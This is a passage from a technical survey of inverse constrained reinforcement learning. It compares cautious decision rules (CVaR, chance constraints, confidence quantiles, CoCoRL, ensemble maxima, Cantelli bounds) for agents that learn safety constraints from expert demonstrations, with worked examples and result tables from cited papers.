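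To correct the bias, Chirra and colleagues raise the budget by a constant δ. In the car task, larger values of δ gave better results. The true cost is sure to stay within the original budget only if δ is no larger than the bias, but the designer doesn't know the bias, and it depends on the policy. Suppose δ is 5 and the learner has wrongly forbidden a harmless strip that the best policy crosses five times. The higher budget allows that policy, but it also allows one that avoids the strip and enters a truly forbidden area five times.

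Learning from demonstrations can produce a similar bias. Kim and colleagues train their constraint network by assigning the label 1 to every state in the policy's runs and −1 to every state in the expert's runs. The best fit to those labels is positive wherever the policy spends more time than the expert, including in harmless states on the way to forbidden ones.

### Choosing more informative demonstrations

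CVaR falls towards the mean as the posterior narrows, so better data can remove excess caution without any change to α. In the two-route calculation at the start, ten demonstrations still left a 26% chance that the unseen route was permitted, if a free expert would use it in only 10% of runs. If the designer picks a start and goal for which a free expert would use the route 90% of the time, a single demonstration either shows that the route is permitted, because the expert takes it, or lowers the chance that it is permitted to 9%.

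*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates this choice. The learner represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw several plausible constraints from the posterior.
2. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the posterior is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should press against the boundary at that point. The learner does this in two ways, because it doesn't know whether the boundary bulges outwards or inwards there.
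4. Ask the expert for demonstrations between these points and update the posterior.

Each round therefore adds at most two demonstrations for every constraint drawn, and the default is three rounds. For most of the chosen points, the learner requires only a 55% probability of safety, and for some it requires only 30%.

In a simulation of a steered vehicle with three obstacles, the method misclassified 1, 0 and 11 of the 2,500 points checked for each obstacle, while a learner with randomly chosen starts and goals misclassified 53, 22 and 127. For a simulated quadcopter, the method's error rate was 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for random choice. The advantage was smaller in a simpler two-dimensional system, at less than one percentage point for three of the four obstacles.

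These errors include safe points marked as forbidden and forbidden points marked as safe, and the paper's maps show fewer of each. But the expert in these simulations was an optimiser that could start anywhere. A designer with a fixed set of recordings can't request demonstrations from new starting points, and it may be unsafe to ask a human driver to start from a place that has a 45% chance of being forbidden.

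### Forbidding only what the expert had reason to do

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, get more information out of the demonstrations that already exist. Their learner knows the reward and sees only safe behaviour. It generates its own examples of forbidden behaviour:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's runs.
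2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, add random noise to the actions, and predict where they would have led.
3. Estimate the reward of the altered steps, including what the expert could have earned afterwards.
4. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, train the constraint to give the altered steps a high average cost.

As with the untaken actions discussed earlier, an alternative is evidence of a constraint only if it earns more reward than the expert's choice, the expert is optimal, and the predictions are exact. The learner discards alternatives that don't earn more instead of marking them as forbidden. A second part of the training keeps the cost of the expert's own states at or below zero and checks whether the constraint can explain why the expert did not seek more reward.

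This reduces one source of overestimation but leaves another. We can conclude only that at least one of the altered steps breaks the constraint, but the training raises the average cost of all of them. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that many steps in these sequences did turn out to be forbidden.

The experiments used four simulated mazes, with about 30,000 expert steps each. The overlap between the learned and the true forbidden area averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that needs data from possibly unsafe behaviour in addition to expert data. This measure can't show whether a constraint forbids too much overall, because it always counts the 15% of the map with the highest cost under each method as forbidden. The results of planning with the learned constraints are more informative.

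| Maze | Steps in violation, ICSDICE | Steps in violation, new method | Reward, ICSDICE | Reward, new method | Reward, true constraint known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | −45.8 | −55.6 | −58.2 |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | −63.4 | −68.5 | −70.2 |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | −47.1 | −48.3 | −48.5 |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | −56.4 | −62.4 | −68.3 |

The new method earned less than ICSDICE in every maze but slightly more than a planner that knew the true constraint. ICSDICE's extra reward therefore probably came from violating the constraint, rather than from the new method being too cautious.

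In five simulated robot tasks with 50 expert runs each, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. Reward rose in two tasks and fell in the other three. The constraint was learned from safe data alone, but the final policies were also trained on recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour.

When the learner knows the form of the constraint, a single demonstration can be enough. In the half-cheetah task, where the robot must not go below position −3, a related method estimated the limit as −2.98. In an ant task with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which forbids almost a full unit of permitted track. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

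### Penalising unfamiliar steps without condemning the run

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, attribute part of the problem to judging whole runs. Some ICRL methods, including that of Anwar and colleagues, score a run by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is permitted. A run of 100 steps at 99% each scores 37%, and one very unfamiliar step can bring any run's score close to zero. Once a run has gone wrong, the agent gains nothing by returning to safety.

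Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores single steps instead. It doesn't learn a cost function. A classifier estimates the probability $I(s)$ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the agent receives

$$R(s,a) = I(s)\,r(s,a) + (1-I(s))\,r_s(s),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $r_s$ is a penalty of zero or less. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state. Without this limit, a high reward could draw the agent into places where it has no evidence of safety.

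Suppose each familiar step earns a reward of 1, each unfamiliar step earns −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted reward is 10 if the agent always stays with the demonstrations and −10 if it never does. If it takes one unfamiliar step and then returns to the demonstrations for good, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore has a reason to return, and it may take a short detour if the detour leads to enough reward later.

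However, SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar states even when they are permitted. With few demonstrations, it would penalise most permitted states. The size of $r_s$ then has much the same role as α, and the demonstrations don't determine it either. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that undemonstrated actions are worth no more than demonstrated ones if $I$ is always 0 or 1, but the result may not hold when $I$ is a probability.

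### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops at the end of a slip road because it can't confirm that any gap is safe may itself cause a collision. The usual argument for caution, which assumes that a collision is worse than a slow merge, doesn't account for this risk.

A learned constraint is likely to miss the danger of stopping. Stopping earns less reward than merging, so demonstrators have a reason to avoid it even when it is safe, and its absence from the demonstrations is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. The learner may therefore give stopping no cost, in which case a lower α raises the estimated cost of merging but leaves the cost of stopping at zero.

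The designer can add the danger of stopping to the cost function by hand. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates.

| Option | Cost under the ten candidates | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0 under nine, 5 under one | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Stop, danger left out | 0 under all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, danger known | 1 under all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stop, danger uncertain | 0 under eight, 6 under two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

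If the danger of stopping is left out, stopping has the lower cost at every tail level. If that danger is known, merging has the lower cost when α is above 0.5, and stopping does when it is below 0.5. In that case, over 1,000 trips, always stopping has a certain total cost of 1,000, while always merging has a 90% chance of a total cost of 0 and a 10% chance of 5,000. A designer might reasonably choose either. If the danger of stopping is also uncertain, merging has the lower cost at all the levels shown, so a cautious learner should merge.

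A low α makes the agent favour inaction only if the cost function omits the harm of inaction or treats it as better understood than the harm of acting. The designer should put both harms on the same scale before choosing α, then find the value at which the agent begins to prefer stopping and decide whether the trade-off is acceptable there.

The same applies to the fallback used when no policy fits the budget. If the car stops by default, each precaution that shrinks the set of allowed policies makes it stop more often. The fallback described earlier, which reduces the tail cost and ignores reward, avoids this if stopping is also assigned a realistic cost.

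## How do other cautious rules compare?

CVaR requires probabilities for the candidate constraints, a scale for the costs and a tail level. Other cautious rules do without at least one of these. Researchers have tested three such rules on constraints learned from demonstrations, and two more only on costs that the agent observes.

### Limiting the chance of a violation

A chance constraint caps the probability that the cost exceeds the budget:

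$$P(X_\pi > \epsilon) \le \alpha .$$

This is equivalent to keeping VaR within the budget, so it doesn't account for how large a violation is. But the rule doesn't require a scale for the costs, which demonstrations of a hard constraint can't provide.

With a chance constraint, the level α still matters when the budget is zero. In the three-route example, a chance constraint at α = 0.2 allows route C, which has a positive cost under two of the ten candidates, and rejects route B, which has a positive cost under four. CVaR with a zero budget allows only route A, whatever the level. Ranking C above B is sensible if the constraint is hard and the sizes of the costs mean nothing.

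Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, apply the idea to robots that must avoid unknown obstacles. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would have made it cheaper. If a path bends for no other reason, an obstacle must touch it at the bend. The method has four steps:

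1. Describe the forbidden region as one or more boxes with unknown edges.
2. Find every set of edge positions under which all the demonstrations are locally optimal.
3. Rule out all other positions, and keep the prior's relative probabilities for those that remain.
4. Plan a path that is safe with probability at least 1 − α under this belief.

For simple dynamics and a uniform prior, any path the planner returns provably meets the limit under the belief, although a lower-cost path may exist. For more complex robots, the planner works from sampled constraints, and the guarantee no longer holds.

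Step 3 treats every constraint that fits the demonstrations as an equally good explanation. Thirty identical demonstrations therefore lead to the same belief as one, whereas under the maximum-entropy model they would make it more likely that an unused route is forbidden. With few demonstrations, there may be no path that meets the limit. The planner can then look for the path most likely to be safe.

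Chou and colleagues tested the method with one, two and five demonstrations. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Demonstrations | Measure | Their method | Optimistic planner | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with an unknown load | 1 | Violations | 0.54 | 9.10 | 1.30 (enforces as many sampled constraints as it can) |
| Robot arm beside a shelf | 2 | Distance moved | 8.19 | 143.31 | 18.24 (no demonstrations) |
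| Quadrotor in a maze | 5 | Control effort | 1.28 | 5.51 | 6.29 (satisfies every possible constraint) |

In the last row, planning for the worst case took almost five times as much effort. However, both quadrotor tests drew the true constraint from the learner's own belief, so they show that the planning works but don't show that the belief is right. The planner also didn't use a fixed α in these tests. It made the plan as safe as possible in the first and traded safety against effort in the other two.

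The robots could also sense obstacles and replan. The arm bumped into a box that was missing from its belief, and no single box was consistent with both the contact and the demonstrations, so the algorithm added a second box to its description. An ICRL agent with no sensor for violations couldn't discover a missing candidate this way.

### A constraint with a stated confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the designer choose a confidence level λ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. It fits a Beta distribution to the share of people who would judge a run safe, then scores the run by the value that this share exceeds with probability λ.

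The network compares the run with each demonstration, and each comparison adds at most one "safe" count and one "unsafe" count to the distribution. If a run closely resembles every demonstration, each comparison adds a full "safe" count to a flat starting distribution. The cost is one minus the score.

| Demonstrations | Mean cost | Cost at 90% confidence | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
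| 10 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The quantile and the CVaR both fall as the number of demonstrations grows, but with only three, even a run just like the expert's has an estimated cost of 0.44 at 90% confidence. A small budget would then rule out the expert's own behaviour.

The guarantee holds only if the Beta distribution has the right spread. Training fits the quantile to the demonstrations, but many combinations of mean and spread give the same quantile. In the paper's check against 500 simulated runs, half of them safe, the network's predicted probabilities that a run is safe were more accurate than those of variational ICRL in four of five robot tasks and about as accurate in the fifth. The check did not measure how often the learned constraint is strict enough.

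The designer can also use the method to decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The designer sets a minimum reward as well as a confidence level. If the policy trained under the learned constraint earns less than the minimum, the designer collects more demonstrations and repeats the process. More data lets the learner relax the constraint at the same confidence, which raises the reward. In a walking task at 80% confidence, raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed.

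The same test would work with CVaR at a fixed tail level. In either case, a low reward doesn't prove that there is too little data, because the true constraint may make the required reward impossible to reach, or training may have failed.

With confidence set at 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% during training in four of the five robot tasks. The exception was the pendulum, where every method did badly. Two further experiments used the walker:

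- At 80% confidence, the violation rate ended below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations.
- With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% in steps reduced both violations and reward.

The paper treats a violation rate below 1 − λ as a sign that the guarantee holds, but the violation rate and 1 − λ measure different things. If the learned constraint is too lax, the policy might break the true constraint in every run or in none. The paper acknowledges that the method can't guarantee a policy without violations. Like Yoo and Seo's experiments, its experiments vary caution and the amount of data separately, and they always use at least 100 demonstrations.

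### Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that works without probabilities over constraints or knowledge of the experts' rewards. It assumes that the experts are safe and that every constraint cost is a weighted sum of known features. It describes each expert by the expected discounted total of each feature, and permits a new policy only if its totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals.

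Suppose the features are time spent close behind another car and time spent braking hard. Three drivers have totals of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). The weighted averages of these totals fill a triangle in which both features are at least 1 and their sum is at most 6.

| New policy | Close following | Hard braking | CoCoRL's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | Permitted |
| Q | 4 | 4 | Forbidden, since the sum is 8 |
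| R | 7 | 0.5 | Forbidden, since hard braking is below 1 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | Forbidden, since both totals are below 1 |

Policy P is equivalent to following the first driver in 25% of runs, the second in 25% and the third in 50%. Its expected cost is the drivers' expected costs averaged in the same proportions. Since each driver's expected cost is within the budget, P's is too, whatever weights the true constraint gives the features.

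Policy Q could be safe or unsafe because the drivers satisfy two possible rules and Q satisfies only one. Q keeps each total within a separate limit of 5 but breaks a limit of 6 on their sum. CVaR would score Q according to how probable each rule is, while CoCoRL forbids Q because the limit on the sum might be the true rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL allows is certain to be safe. CoCoRL therefore acts like CVaR as α approaches zero, with a posterior that gives some probability to every constraint of this form.

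If the drivers are optimal as well as safe, and their rewards are also weighted sums of the features, then R and S must break the constraint. Apart from ties, any reward that makes the second driver's behaviour the best of the three gives R an even higher value, so that driver would have chosen R if it were allowed. The same argument applies to the first driver and S. If the drivers are safe but not necessarily optimal, S may be harmless, but CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. A designer who knew that less was safer could permit S as well.

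CoCoRL is very restrictive when there are few experts. With one expert, a new policy must match that expert's totals exactly, and with two, its totals must lie on the line segment between theirs. The learner also has to estimate each expert's totals from recorded runs. Suppose the example has three true constraints, the discount factor is 0.9, and the designer wants 95% confidence that no permitted policy exceeds a budget by more than 0.5. The sample-size theorem by Lindner and colleagues then requires about 210 runs per driver. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives about 1,040, since total costs can range from 0 to 10.

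The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the only feature is sideways position. Driving straight into the obstacle has the same average position as an equal mixture of the two, so CoCoRL would permit it. A weighted sum of positions can't express the rule against hitting the obstacle, so CoCoRL can't represent the true constraint. A posterior can also leave out the true constraint.

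In grid worlds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, even when the goals or the randomness of the environment changed, while methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations and ignored the constraints did not. Other tests used a simulated road junction. In one, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight. CoCoRL kept violations low in all the junction tests, but needed about 200 demonstrated policies to achieve a high return. The reward-based methods usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

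When the optimiser found no policy in the permitted set, the car stood still before the junction and received no reward. Lindner and colleagues assume that standing still is safe, but a designer would have to check this on a real road.

### The highest prediction in an ensemble

A learner with an ensemble of cost critics can use the highest prediction instead of choosing a tail level. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history, without retraining. These agents observe their costs and don't learn a hidden constraint from demonstrations, so the results carry over to inverse constrained reinforcement learning only by analogy.

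At each step, the method compares the highest predicted remaining cost of each action with the remaining budget. If the prediction exceeds the budget by $k$, the method multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-k}$. Suppose 2 units of the budget remain, and two equally weighted actions have highest predicted costs of 1 and 4. The first keeps its weight and the second is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so the agent still takes the second action 12% of the time.

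The highest prediction equals the CVaR at a low enough tail level, but how cautious it is depends on the size of the ensemble. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two critics, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. It keeps rising as the ensemble grows, whereas the CVaR at a fixed α approaches a limit.

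Kwon and colleagues prove a single-step bound on the margin, which is the remaining budget minus the highest predicted cost. The best margin available at the next step is at least the current action's margin minus two terms, one for inconsistency between the critic's successive predictions and one for errors in predicting the next state. They state that the bound does not certify safety over a whole run.

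They compared agents of the same type with and without the method, on tasks that differed from those in training. The table shows averages per episode.

| Task | Return, without | Return, with | Cost, without | Cost, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In two navigation tasks, the new method's cost was higher in the first few episodes and then 20% to 25% lower. When tested with a range of budgets, it mostly stayed within budget unless the budget was close to zero. The half-cheetah's return fell by 39%, which Kwon and colleagues link to unusually large errors in predicting the next state. The method also adds training terms that change what the agent learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the maximum.

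### A bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of exceeding the budget using only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any $t > 0$:

$$P(X \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+t^2} .$$

Setting $t$ to the gap between the budget and the mean, and requiring the right side to be at most α, gives the rule

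$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma \le \epsilon .$$

The left side is the upper limit on CVaR given earlier for the Gaussian critic, so the rule is at least as strict as CVaR at the same level. At α = 0.2, it gives route C a score of 5, equal to its CVaR, and route B a score of 1.84, above its CVaR of 1.5. At α = 0.02, it adds seven standard deviations to the mean. Like other rules based on the standard deviation, it can reject a route whose cost is never higher than that of a route it accepts.

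The argument for accepting this extra strictness is that it makes training less noisy. Training estimates the constraint and its gradient from a batch of $N$ runs, and only some of the runs contribute to each estimate:

- To estimate the probability of a violation directly, only the runs that exceed the budget count. They make up a share $p$ of the batch.
- To estimate CVaR, only the runs in the tail count, a share α.
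- To estimate the mean and variance, every run with a nonzero cost counts, a share $f$.

Tangri and Calliess measure noise by the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under their assumptions, this ratio is proportional to $1/(pN)$, $1/(\alpha N)$ and $1/(fN)$ respectively, so the CVaR signal gets noisier as α falls, while the Cantelli signal does not. In a simplified case where every run that counts contributes 1 and every other run contributes 0, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a typical error of 22% when 2% of runs count, and 3% when half do.

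This advantage holds only if costs are "dense" ($f$ is greater than α), a few extreme runs don't dominate the mean and variance, and the terms of the Cantelli constraint don't nearly cancel.

The closest comparison is between Canary, the paper's own method, and CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR and also restricts how far each update can change the policy. The experiments used α = 0.02 and 30 training runs per task.

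| Task | Violation rate, CVaR-CPO | Violation rate, Canary | Training runs within the limit, CVaR-CPO | Training runs within the limit, Canary | Reward, CVaR-CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% | 123 | 81 |
| Navigation among hazards | 1.5% | 1.1% | 87% | 87% | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Icy lake | 2.0% | 1.6% | 53% | 87% | 0.93 | 0.67 |

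Canary had the lowest average violation rate in every task but earned 28% to 38% less reward than CVaR-CPO. The table doesn't separate the improvement due to less noise from that due to a stricter rule. A fairer test would lower the CVaR budget until both methods earned the same reward, then compare their violation rates.

In the ant and navigation tasks, every Canary run ended without satisfying the Cantelli constraint, but most runs still kept the violation rate below 2% because the inequality is loose. A Gaussian formula would not have provided this protection. Given the means and standard deviations that Canary reached, it would have underestimated the violation rate in the ant task by a factor of about two million.

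The comparison so far concerns randomness between runs when the costs are known. For a learned constraint, the draws come from the posterior over candidates, and $f$ is the share of candidates that give the policy any cost. A policy that crosses many undemonstrated states may have some cost under most candidates, in which case the Cantelli rule would make better use of the draws. But ten draws would usually miss a cost that has a 1% probability, as in the earlier example, and if no other candidate gave the route a cost, the Cantelli bound would then be zero too. Noise is easier to reduce with a learned constraint, since the learner can draw more candidates without running the policy again.

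### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it limits | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over candidates | Average cost over the worst share α | A posterior, comparable costs and enough draws in the tail | Too low if the posterior neglects the true constraint; may leave no policy within the budget |
| Chance constraint | Probability of a violation | A belief about constraints, but no cost scale for a hard constraint | Accepts rare violations of any size |
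| Confidence quantile | Chance that the learned constraint is too lax | A well-calibrated distribution for each run | Can reject even the expert's behaviour when data is scarce; a poor fit makes the stated confidence wrong |
| Mixtures of demonstrated behaviour | Expected cost under every constraint that fits | Safe experts, the right features and accurate feature totals | Permits almost nothing with few experts; unsafe if a feature is missing |
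| Ensemble maximum | Highest predicted cost | Critics that disagree where data is missing | Misses shared errors; gets stricter as the ensemble grows |
| Cantelli bound | Probability of exceeding the budget, whatever the distribution's shape | Accurate mean and variance | Gives up reward; misses rare costs that are absent from the sample |
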